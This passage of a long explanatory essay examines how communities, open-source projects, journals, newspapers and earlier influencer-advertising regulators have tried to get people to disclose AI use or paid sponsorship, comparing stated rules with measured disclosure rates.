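Another problem for volunteers is that sharing how they spot AI writing can help people disguise it. The clean-up project publishes a detailed list of the signs of AI writing, which helps thousands of editors and presumably makes their judgements more consistent. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released an add-on that tells a chatbot to avoid the signs on the list. The Reddit researchers left their moderators' telltale signs out of the published paper so that it wouldn't help people evade the moderators, but a volunteer community can't easily train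 new members in secret.

### Software projects that ask contributors to say so

Several open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders, have kept disclosure of AI use where forums chose bans. This is partly because maintainers, the people who run a project, have to review each proposed change before accepting it, and knowing that AI wrote it helps them decide what to check.

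Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, adopted its policy on AI-assisted contributions in October 2025. Contributors must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution is unchanged output from an AI tool, and the policy encourages disclosure in other cases where it would be useful. The person who submits the work is its author and is responsible for all of it. Members report suspected violations to the project's council, and keeping these reports private should reduce public pile-ons.

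The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, asks contributors who use AI to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" that names the tool and model. The project already required contributors to sign off every change, certifying that they had the right to submit it. Its guidance forbids AI agents to add that signature, so a person must take responsibility for each change. The guidance sets no special penalty for leaving out the "Assisted-by" line, and each maintainer decides how to respond.

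In 2025, before the kernel had these rules, experienced kernel developer Sasha Levin revealed in a talk that a language model had written a change the project had accepted under his name. Reviewers hadn't known. Steven Rostedt, who maintains that part of the kernel, said he would have looked at the change more closely if he had known. Levin kept his position, and the case helped start the discussion that led to the written guidance. He probably felt able to mention it on stage because a respected member who volunteers the truth about one change has little to fear.

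Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, doubts that documentation will do much about bad contributions, because people who send in careless AI output won't label it. He is surely right about those people, but the label still helps with other contributors, just as posting the rules helped r/science.

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, uses AI heavily himself. In August 2025 he began requiring contributors to disclose any AI assistance and how extensive it was, except for trivial uses such as completing a single word. He argued that hiding it was rude to the person who had to review the code. Careless contributions kept coming, and by early 2026 the project had added restrictions. Outsiders could submit AI-assisted code only for problems the maintainers had already agreed to fix, and those who sent in bad AI work risked a ban and public ridicule.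 The project's maintainers were exempt because they had already earned trust.

Hashimoto then released Vouch, a system in which a project accepts contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Members can also denounce someone, and projects can share their lists. In Ostrom's terms, he drew a boundary around the group. Disclosure remained compulsory, but the rule now applied to people who could lose their standing in the project.

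None of these projects can easily measure compliance with its own rules. Anyone can count the "Assisted-by" lines in the kernel's public history, but a change without that line, or a novel without a label, may involve no AI or a great deal of it.

### Members and strangers

| Community | Who can take part | What it asks about AI | What a violator faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large subreddits with AI rules | Almost anyone with an account | Usually no AI, sometimes a label | Removal of the post, possibly a ban |
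| Archive of Our Own | Anyone with an account | An optional tag | Nothing from the site |
| English Wikipedia | Almost anyone | No AI-written article text, with two exceptions | Deletion, warnings, then a block |
| Fedora | Anyone whose work passes review | Disclosure of substantial unchanged AI output | A private report to the council |
| Linux kernel | Anyone who signs off and passes review | A line naming the tool | The maintainer's decision |
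| Ghostty | People a member has vouched for | Disclosure of nearly all AI use | Rejection, a ban or public denunciation |

The more people have built up in a community, the more expulsion hurts them. A Wikipedia editor with ten years of contributions or a kernel developer whose colleagues know his name would lose a great deal, like Ann, the novelist who plans to write ten more books, while someone who opened an account this morning would lose a few minutes' work. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can change their names freely, no arrangement does substantially better than distrusting every newcomer until he has proved himself, even though most newcomers are honest and some will leave. Vouch applies roughly this idea. Some subreddits apply it less strictly by requiring a minimum score before someone can post, although a moderator of r/news described operators who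 used automated comments to build up the score first.

The other limit is moderators' time. Suppose that a forum's moderators can examine 60 suspicious posts a day and recognise 80% of the AI posts among them. If 100 people a day each hide AI use in one post, and all those posts look suspicious, the moderators catch 48. If 400 people do, the moderators still catch 48, and the chance of detection β falls from 48% to 12%. Moderators remove the posts they catch, which destroys the posts' value. By the earlier formula, disclosing is then the better choice only for people whose posts would lose less than a share β of their value from a label. As β falls from 48% to 12%, fewer people meet that condition, so more would hide AI use and the chance of detection would fall again. This could explain why the disclosure rule at r/CryptoCurrency failed so quickly.

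A project that reviews everything before accepting it is in a stronger position, because a surge in submissions lengthens the queue without letting unreviewed work through. The maintainers can still run out of time, and then honest contributors wait longer or give up. Automated checks that take little effort to run may reduce the maintainers' work, though less for code than for prose.

Private communities can also choose whom to admit, which is largely why they can enforce their norms. Ghostty can turn away strangers because it needs only a few good contributors. A forum that depends on new questions can't be so selective, and a reader choosing a novel can't ask who vouched for its author. Even in Shasta County, the neighbours had no good way to deal with a man who didn't care about his reputation, and some of them eventually asked the county government to change the law.

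## Scientific journals and newspapers: disclosure on the honour system

Informal pressure should work best on people like researchers and journalists, who sign their work, depend on being trusted and can't easily start again under another name. Most leading journals have a written rule on AI, but editors seldom check whether authors follow it, so compliance rests largely on conscience and fear of embarrassment. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to disclose their AI use, and in *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* it warns editors that authors may not do so even when asked.

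### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

He and Bu then searched the methods and acknowledgment sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 disclosures of AI help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43% in early 2025. They also estimated how much AI text the papers contained, using a statistical method that works on large groups of papers but can't classify individual ones. For early 2025, their estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate, or about 17%.

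AI text spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure, so the policies don't seem to have made disclosure more likely either. This comparison is crude because journals publish very different numbers of papers and some of the rules were new. The search would also have missed disclosures made only in a cover letter.

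Journals that ask every author whether they used AI get more disclosures. BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, made the question compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted 1,431 disclosures in the next 25,114 submissions, or 5.7%. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

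Readers may never see these answers. At one of those journals, JAMA Network Open, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of the 7,251 articles the journal published from January 2022 to March 2025, and only 15 (0.2%) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. The search included articles from before ChatGPT's release and excluded uses such as coding, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the gap suggests that many authors disclose AI use to editors but not to readers, or that journals reject manuscripts with disclosed AI use more often.

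The highest disclosure rate comes from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which has also estimated how many authors should disclose. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts in manuscripts submitted to ten AACR journals. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes Nature's report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR requires it. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions.

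| Where | AI text detected | AI use disclosed | Disclosed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 | about 17% | 0.43% | readers |
| JAMA Network Open, 2022 to March 2025 | 2.7% | 0.2% | readers |
| AACR journals, first half of 2025 | 36% | 9% | editors |
| BMJ Group, April to November 2024 | not measured | 5.7% | editors |
| JAMA Network, September 2023 to May 2025 | not measured | 2.7% | editors |

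### How far detector errors could change the picture

False alarms can't explain the gap at the cancer journals. The detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT, or 0.22%. A bigger problem is that it can't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, the association's policy requires authors to describe in detail any new text that AI produced, but treats revising or translating their own text as a separate, limited case. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so much of the flagged text is probably translation or polishing. If half of the flagged manuscripts needed no detailed disclosure, 18% of authors should have disclosed and 9% did, so compliance could be as high as one half instead of one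 quarter.

The detector Originality.ai flagged 195 articles in JAMA Network Open, but only 6 of the 15 whose authors disclosed AI help. If it catches 40% of all AI-assisted articles, there were about 490, and the 15 with disclosures make up 3% of them. The share among flagged articles is also 3% (6 of 195). Missed cases therefore increase the number of undisclosed articles without changing the proportion disclosed, provided that the detector catches disclosed and undisclosed use equally often. It probably catches undisclosed use less often, since some of those authors disguise the text, and then the true proportion is below 3%.

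False alarms have the opposite effect. In some months before chatbots became popular, Originality.ai flagged as many as 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flagged 2% of articles throughout, only about 50 of the 195 flags would be correct, and the disclosure rate among them would be 12%. These percentages are based on only 15 disclosures, so any of them could be far off, but disclosure remains uncommon after every correction.

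### Newspapers

Newspapers have codes of conduct, but few have told the public what they allow AI to do. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers, two of whom work for Pangram's maker, then read 200 flagged articles from 200 different newspapers. Seven of the articles disclosed AI use, and the researchers found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers.

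A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 78% of Pangram's AI labels in a separate sample. If Pangram were wrong every time the two disagreed, about 157 of the 200 articles would involve AI, and the disclosure rate would still be under 5%.

Reputation seems to affect who uses AI. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Most of the opinion writers it flagged were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Among veteran columnists the rate was below 0.5%. A guest has less to lose with a newspaper's readers than a columnist does, just as a stranger on a forum has less to lose than a long-standing member. But columnists are also practised writers who have less use for a chatbot, and a senator's staff may have drafted the senator's article. Whatever the explanation, the pattern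 concerns AI use rather than disclosure, and hardly any of those who used AI disclosed it.

### Why researchers stay silent

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers in 2026. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, and 44% worried that disclosing would harm how others saw their work. One respondent, unsure what to disclose, tried to make any AI use undetectable. Nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). That share seems too low, since fewer than one submission in ten carries a disclosure. Perhaps many researchers sincerely believe that their AI use is exempt.

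The rules give them some reason to think so. In a sample of orthopaedic and general medical journals, *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* found that 28 of 29 AI policies required disclosure. Eleven specified the methods section and four a separate section, while others specified the cover letter or gave no location. Many journals exempt grammar checks but not editing, and Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, considers the criteria unclear. Of the BMJ authors who did disclose, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, so some authors report the kind of help that others leave out.

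Avi Staiman trains researchers in using AI and owns an editing company. His article *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) describes a young researcher who doesn't disclose using AI for tasks he could have done himself. Readers of the researcher's papers can't know that he follows this rule.

Staiman thinks authors don't disclose AI use mainly out of fear, because a single hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. If an editor and three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of holding admitted AI use against the author, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Authors may recognise this risk from their own attitudes, since Staiman finds that researchers trust their own judgement about using AI but not other people's. Some authors respond by hiding their AI use, and his company now gets a surge of requests to remove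 the signs of AI from texts.

Mathematicians also worry about credit. Readers can check a proof wherever it came from, but an author may fear that they will take "AI helped" to mean that AI had the idea. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) calls this a coordination problem. As in Granovetter's crowd, each author waits for somebody else to go first. The essay suggests a plain statement for typesetting, literature searches and checking computations, and a separate, specific one for help with the proof strategy. An author who used AI only for the tasks in the plain statement could then say so without seeming to admit that it helped with the strategy.

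Poor record-keeping also hinders disclosure. Only 36% of researchers in the Oxford survey recorded their AI use as they worked. Someone who polished a paragraph with AI eight months before submission may not remember which tool she used or how much it changed.

### What exposure costs

Journals sometimes punish authors for not disclosing AI use. In 2023 *Physica Scripta* published a paper containing the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript, and the publisher decided to retract the paper because they hadn't declared it. Staiman says that some publishers have suggested treating such failures as research misconduct, but that authors know journals rarely check.

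At the cancer journals, editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts with AI text before sending them to reviewers, wherever the authors worked. These rejections weren't necessarily a penalty for hiding AI use. Authors with weak papers may rely on AI more, and editors may have rejected those papers for their weakness without suspecting AI use.

Criticism for not disclosing AI use can also be out of proportion to the offence. Brandon Yates, a composer, published a theoretical physics paper without declaring that he had used AI, and the criticism led to an article on Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problem papers. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), Yates writes that the article largely exonerated him. He says the submission form never asked about AI, and that the rule was on the publisher's central site, at least three pages away from the journal's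 instructions. By his account, the dispute was about who he was, not whether the physics was correct.

News organisations punish more quickly. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which most of the books didn't exist. Its supplier, King Features, ended its relationship with the freelance writer and said he had used AI without disclosing it. The Washington Sun removed or updated articles that had improperly used AI, and replaced at least one with an editor's note (Editor and Publisher, *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*). At the *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, editors may dismiss any staff member who uses generative AI to produce content. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such mishaps in the trade publication Press Gazette, now takes nearly half an hour to read.

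Most of these cases came to light through a blunder, such as an invented book or a stray button label. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at a Toronto magazine, became suspicious of a freelancer's pitch and found that the writer had placed fake stories in major newsrooms. Blunders aren't rare. Russell and colleagues found at least one false or fabricated claim in 41 of 100 articles labelled as AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 labelled as human-written. But a journalist who checks the chatbot's text and corrects its errors removes most of the evidence. Concern for their reputation therefore deters journalists from using AI carelessly far more than it deters them from leaving careful use undisclosed.

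### Should journals require disclosure at all?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to demand detailed disclosures of AI use. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he draws on his work as a reviewer for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he reviewed, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were easy to spot. The others took more effort to identify, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. The researchers who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it and were testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees.

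He argues that AI has made it easy to write something that looks like a proof, while checking one takes as long as ever. A reviewer who knows that a model produced the later sections can read those first. The Linux maintainer made the same point about code when he said he would have looked harder at a change if he had known AI wrote it. *A Modest Proposal*, by Peter Woit of Columbia University, goes further and asks mathematicians to explain how they used AI agents to reach a result, as experimental scientists explain their methods.

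SODA already required disclosure, and the people who wasted Kretschmer's time ignored the rule. They would presumably ignore a longer one. He blames the rule's vague wording and the fact that few violators were disciplined, and says that even well-meaning authors seldom wrote enough to be useful. He is probably right that a precise rule is easier to enforce, because a committee can reject a paper for a false statement without arguing about the paper's quality. The committee still has to show that the statement is false, though, and a conference that does this routinely is no longer relying on honour.

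The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, edited by Harlan Krumholz, has taken the opposite position and no longer requires authors to disclose AI use. A review article had earlier cited the journal's policy as an example of the disclosure rules that medicine needed, according to the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024). Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, summarises Krumholz's editorial and agrees with it. On this view, authors are responsible for everything they publish, whoever or whatever wrote it, and should still report AI used to conduct the research in the methods section. Disclosure doesn't help anyone judge whether the results support the conclusions, and people also make mistakes such as citing the wrong paper or misspecifying a model.

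Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, adds that disclosure burdens honest authors, who have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones leave the box empty. No detector can show whether someone asked a chatbot for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself. Reviewers grow suspicious of those who admit AI use and may not believe those who deny it. He also expects the rules to look as quaint as declaring the use of a spellchecker would today. Yet he requires his own students to disclose AI use because he wants to know what they practised, though he is increasingly unsure how much he learns from their answers.

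Krumholz's position relies on holding authors responsible for errors, but that is too weak a safeguard if nobody discovers them. An author suffers for a false reference only if someone looks it up, and reviewers don't have time to look everything up. The JAMA Network's revised rules hold authors responsible for all content, as NISO stresses in *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), and still require them to disclose AI use. Leung (2026) argues in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* that an AI tool is a research instrument, which authors should describe as carefully as any other.

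The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Krumholz would still have authors report AI that helped to conduct a study. In mathematics, finding the proof is the study, so his rule would cover most of what Kretschmer cares about there. They still disagree about help with the prose. Turner's argument is strong on this point, since a cardiologist learns almost nothing about a trial from knowing that a model shortened a paragraph. It is weaker when the model interpreted the results, and the reader can't tell which of the two happened.

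Yates objects to disclosure for a different reason, arguing that every declaration that names ChatGPT or Claude is free advertising and helps companies take credit for researchers' work. Journals could avoid this by asking what the AI did instead of which one was used. They would lose information that matters for repeating an analysis, but the tool's name matters little when it was only used to polish the English.

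### Have stricter rules changed anything?

Several publishers tightened or clarified their rules in 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) describes the JAMA Network's changes from August. Authors may not use AI to generate references or to draft opinion pieces and letters. They needn't disclose using it to check grammar and spelling. For other AI help with a manuscript, they must give the software's name, version and maker, the dates of use, and what it did. This removes much of the vagueness, but few authors keep the records it requires.

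In October, JMIR Publications (2023), a publisher of digital health journals, updated its policy to note that authors now answer a dedicated question about AI and that the journal publishes the answer, so readers see the disclosure as well as editors. *PLOS Medicine* explained its own new rules on 2 December. According to the International Science Council (2026), a group working towards a global standard hasn't settled which uses authors should disclose, or whether journals should require an answer.

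None of these publishers appears to have released disclosure rates from after the changes, so nobody can yet say whether the changes worked. The nearest evidence comes from the cancer journals, which in late 2023 banned reviewers from using generative AI. Detections in reviewers' reports fell for a quarter, then began rising again. By 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews.

The JAMA Network's disclosure rate will be worth watching but hard to interpret. It was already rising by about 0.13 percentage points a month before the new rules, so only a faster rise would suggest that they had an effect. The ban on AI-drafted opinion pieces and letters could even lower the rate. People writing letters and commentaries used to disclose AI use more often than those writing original research, and the ban gives them a reason to stop disclosing it.

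## Influencer advertising: what happened to an earlier disclosure norm

Bloggers had to decide whether to disclose that a company had paid for a post, and influencers, social media users who earn money by posting about brands, now face the same choice. Their business was worth an estimated US$33 billion in 2025, according to Statista figures quoted by the Rotman School of Management. Followers trust a recommendation more if they think it is unpaid, so an influencer gains by not disclosing payment, much as a novelist gains by not mentioning AI. Bloggers, marketers and regulators have spent about twenty years trying to make disclosure normal, but in most places most paid posts still carry no label.

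### The quarrel over PayPerPost

In 2006 a company called PayPerPost began paying bloggers to write about advertisers' products, without requiring them to disclose the payment. One blogger signed up, searched for posts about an advertiser called WeddingStrategies, and found several from the previous few days, none of which disclosed the payment, according to *So I signed up for PayPerPost* (2006). The blogger thought this was unethical and expected reputable bloggers and advertisers to avoid PayPerPost.

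Some advertisers with reputations to protect used the service but required bloggers to say that their posts were sponsored. ClickZ's *Paid Blogging Trend Hits a Nerve, Spurs Competition* reports that the electronics company HP would require this in an upcoming campaign for a digital camera, and that Fox's Speed channel had already done so for a television show. Without such a requirement, the blogger Brian Reilly, who had written more than 400 paid posts since August, marked them only with the tag "PayPerPost".

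That December PayPerPost made disclosure compulsory. Its chief executive, Ted Murphy, said disclosure had been controversial since the launch, according to Fox News' *Bloggers Must Disclose Paid Posts, Advertising Broker Says*. Other bloggers had been questioning the ethics of hidden payments, and on 7 December staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had written that hiding them could sometimes break the law against deception. It is impossible to say which pressure mattered more.

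Bloggers could easily satisfy the new rule by putting a general statement elsewhere on the blog, where a reader who arrived from a search engine might never see it. MediaPost's *PayPerPost Beefs Up Disclosure Policies* reports that about two months later the company began requiring a small button on sponsored posts. The button also advertised PayPerPost by inviting other bloggers to sign up.

This is probably the best example of informal pressure working on paid posts. The critics embarrassed a single company that could write a rule for everyone it paid, so they didn't have to persuade thousands of bloggers one at a time.

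### Codes and pledges

The marketing trade was also writing rules for itself. In 2005 the Word of Mouth Marketing Association (WOMMA), a new trade body, published a draft ethics code that asked people promoting a product to be honest about whom they worked for, what they thought of it and who they were. ClickZ's *WOMMA Puts Forth Ethical Guidelines* reports that the association hoped self-regulation would prevent legislation, but hadn't decided how to enforce the code or whether members would have to follow it. In MediaPost's *WOMMA Advocates Transparency For Buzz Marketers*, a marketer named Balter, whose firm BzzAgent recruited people to talk about products, said "you can't force people to do anything". WOMMA later told the FTC that it had about 400 members, who promised to abide by the code. Most were companies that commissioned, ran or measured promotions, and most of the bloggers who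 had to make the disclosures were not members.

In July 2009 four American bloggers launched Blog with Integrity (2009), a pledge to disclose interests clearly, treat others with respect and take responsibility for one's words. More than 1,600 bloggers signed in about three months, and the founders ran free online classes on how to disclose. The founders did not describe any way to check whether signers kept the pledge.

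A pledge like this can still support a norm, because 1,600 public signatures are some evidence that other bloggers follow the rule and think people should. But signing was free, so a blogger who hid payments could ignore the pledge or sign it anyway. The "human authored" marks on books have the same weakness.

### The FTC steps in

The FTC published new guides on endorsements on 5 October 2009, less than three months after the pledge began. They took effect on 1 December and were the first update since 1980. According to JOLT Digest's *Context for the Net*, bloggers should disclose any material connection to a company whose product they endorse. The guides interpret an existing ban on deceptive practices. An FTC official, quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2009), said that a blogger paid per post had to disclose the payment, but that "the primary responsibility falls upon the advertiser".

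Enforcement came slowly, and *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) describes the main steps. In December 2015 the FTC stated that its rules applied to social media, and around that time it began cases against several brands, including the film company Warner Bros. and the fashion brand Lord & Taylor. In 2017 it sent letters to 90 prominent influencers and marketers reminding them to disclose. It also issued guidance in 2017 and 2019 on which words influencers should use and where to put them.

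The FTC relied mainly on consumers' complaints to find violations, and by early 2025 it had not fined a single influencer. The only brand to pay a fine was Teami, a tea and skincare company. It paid $1 million, about the price of four celebrity posts. If a brand buys 100 such posts at $250,000 each and disclosure labels would reduce their value by 10%, hiding the payments saves it $2.5 million, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to pay that fine.

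### How often people disclose paid posts

Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, studied affiliate links, which earn a creator a commission when somebody buys through them. In August and September 2017 they collected 515,999 YouTube videos and about 2.1 million Pinterest pins (saved images with links). They found the videos by searching for random beginnings of video identifiers, so that popular videos weren't overrepresented. They identified affiliate links by patterns in the web addresses and found them on 3,472 videos and 18,237 pins. Creators disclosed the links on 10.5% of those videos and 7% of those pins. The researchers searched only English descriptions, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

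Hidden sponsorship is harder to count when a post has no link that reveals it. Ershov, He and Seiler collected every Twitter post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. About 773,000 carried a label such as #ad, and 100.7 million did not. They trained software to distinguish the language of labelled advertisements from everyday language, and it classified 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts as paid.

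That figure needs correcting, because the software makes mistakes. In tests it recognised 89.2% of paid posts and wrongly flagged 8.2% of unpaid ones. If *x* is the true share of paid posts, the software should flag

0.892*x* + 0.082(1 − *x*) = 0.24,

which gives an *x* of about 19.5%. After a small adjustment for posts used in training, this comes to almost 19 million hidden advertisements, or 96% of all paid posts.

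The estimate depends on the 8.2%, which comes from a test whose unpaid posts contained obviously casual phrases such as "laugh out loud". The software may wrongly flag ordinary posts more often. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, *x* would be about 6% and the hidden share about 88%. A version that Ershov and colleagues deliberately biased towards finding few hidden advertisements still gave 82%. The conclusion is hard to overturn because labels are so rare that hidden advertisements would outnumber labelled ones even if only one unlabelled post in a hundred was paid for.

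*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) covers about a million posts made between 2010 and 2022 by 400 influencers, 100 from each of four countries. The software used in the study to find unlabelled advertisements caught 151 of the 224 that human coders had found in a sample of American posts.

The European Commission and national consumer authorities checked 576 influencers and reported in 2024 that only 20% systematically disclosed advertising. This figure is a share of influencers, while the other studies measure shares of posts. If a fifth of influencers label every advertisement, the rest label half, and all post equal numbers of them, 60% of advertisements carry a label. Ershov and colleagues also cite smaller checks by authorities in Britain, France, Spain and Ireland, which found that between 50% and 80% of advertising was undisclosed.

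| Source | What it covers | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | YouTube videos with affiliate links, 2017 | 10.5% |
| Mathur and colleagues | Pinterest pins with affiliate links, 2017 | 7% |
| Ershov and colleagues | Paid Twitter posts about 268 brands, 2014–21 | 4%, at most 18% |
| Bertaglia and colleagues | Paid Instagram posts, United States | 12% |
| Bertaglia and colleagues | Paid Instagram posts, Brazil | 15% |
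| Bertaglia and colleagues | Paid Instagram posts, Netherlands | 7% |
| Bertaglia and colleagues | Paid Instagram posts, Germany | 78% |
| National checks in four countries | Influencer advertising | 20–50% |

In the Twitter data, the average brand's disclosure rate rose slowly, from 1.6% in 2014 to 5.6% in 2021, while the FTC was issuing guidance and warning letters. At that pace, it would reach 50% around the end of the century.

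### What moved the numbers

In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising rules applied to social media and explained how to comply. In June 2017, a fitness YouTuber had to pay more than €10,000 for an unlabelled video, and a court in Hagen fined a fashion influencer the same year. By October 2018, labelled advertisements made up 35% of all posts by the German influencers in the Instagram study.

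The Netherlands is a useful comparison because the same European rules on unfair practices apply there. No Dutch court had ruled on influencer marketing under those rules by the time Bertaglia and colleagues wrote, and Dutch influencers labelled only about 7% of their advertisements. The rules alone were therefore not enough to get most advertisements labelled. Bertaglia and colleagues caution that other differences between the countries, such as access to legal advice, could also matter.

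The German figure of 78% is probably too high. Some courts held that nearly everything a commercial account posted was advertising, and law firms advised influencers to label posts as a precaution, so some labels must be on posts nobody had paid for. If a third of the labels were on unpaid posts, and the software missed half of the hidden advertisements, the true disclosure rate would be about 54%. That is consistent with other research cited by Ershov and colleagues, which puts the German rate at 40 to 60%. Even 40% is several times the rate in the other three countries.

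The best evidence that enforcement caused the change comes from Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*. They compared German influencers with similar ones in Spain, which didn't tighten its rules, before and after late 2016. Wang and Liang used the same method to study Kickstarter's AI policy. In an earlier draft (2021), Ershov and Mitchell reported matching 618 Germans with 560 Spaniards, from 12,000 influencers, by topic, number of posts and popularity. They found that labelled posts made up about 5% of the total before the change, and that the German share then rose by 9.1 percentage points relative to Spain.

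But the Germans also posted more advertisements. The published paper reports a 12% increase in sponsored content, and followers saw a larger share of hidden advertisements. In the draft, the share of unlabelled posts that were actually advertisements rose by between 1.6 and 5.5 points, depending on the software. One reason for caution is that the researchers trained the software on German posts from 2018, so it may have been better at detecting German advertisements from after the change. A simple list of commercial keywords, which needed no training, showed a smaller rise in advertising of 1.9 points.

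Ershov and Mitchell explain the increase with a model of what followers believe. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts are paid for and none is labelled. A follower can only assume that any given post has a 70% chance of being sincere. If a new rule leads influencers to label 15 of the paid posts, 70 of the remaining 85 are sincere, so the chance for an unlabelled post rises to 82%. Labelled advertisements lose most of their audience, while hidden ones do better than before. Whether influencers then advertise more or less depends on which effect is larger. In separate work, Mitchell has suggested that labels could reduce what each advertisement earns and so lead influencers to post more of them.

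It is less clear how much labelling an advertisement reduces engagement. Ershov and Mitchell found that in Germany after 2016, labelled advertisements got roughly half as many likes as unpaid posts, while hidden advertisements got nearly as many as unpaid ones. Bertaglia and colleagues instead found slightly more likes and comments on labelled advertisements than on hidden ones, 56,300 against 52,000 on average, and concluded that labels do little harm. But their averages combine accounts of very different sizes, and a few celebrities dominate them. Ershov and Mitchell compared posts by the same person, which is closer to the choice an influencer makes. However, influencers may label mainly their most blatant advertisements, which followers would like less even without a label.

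Many influencers believe that platforms show labelled posts to fewer people, which may lead them to leave advertisements unlabelled even if the belief is wrong. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that checking this would require data on how platforms moderate and rank posts. An author who believes that an AI tag will reduce her story's readership has the same reason to leave the tag off.

### How the label became standard

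Mathur and colleagues found that creators, left to themselves, disclosed affiliate links in wordings that ranged from "(aff link)" to an invitation to bookmark an Amazon link to support the show. The FTC had advised creators to explain that they earn a commission, because people may not know what an affiliate link is, but only about 2% of the videos and pins with such links included that explanation. In an experiment with 1,791 people, the full explanation helped viewers of Pinterest pins recognise an advertisement, but not viewers of YouTube videos. Even when the researchers showed people the disclosure directly, the short "affiliate link" version was only half as effective as the explanation.

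Several organizations gradually settled on shorter, shared forms of disclosure. PayPerPost's button was an early example, and by 2012 WOMMA maintained a disclosure guide for social media. The FTC's later guidance suggested #ad and #sponsored. In 2017 Instagram added a "paid partnership" tag, which appears above the picture and names the brand. The tag appeared on 31% of labelled posts from Brazil, 27% from the Netherlands, 10% from the United States and 3% from Germany. German influencers mostly put a plain word such as "Werbung" (advertising) at the start of the caption. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court confirmed that a label has to be in clear German and can't be one hashtag buried among many.

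A shared label such as #ad helps a disclosure norm because readers recognise it without having to interpret it. Creators can also look for it on colleagues' posts to see whether they disclose. It makes violations easier to criticise, since a critic can point to a missing #ad but would have to debate whether "support the show" counts as disclosure. The studies above could count labels across millions of posts only because people used a small set of terms.

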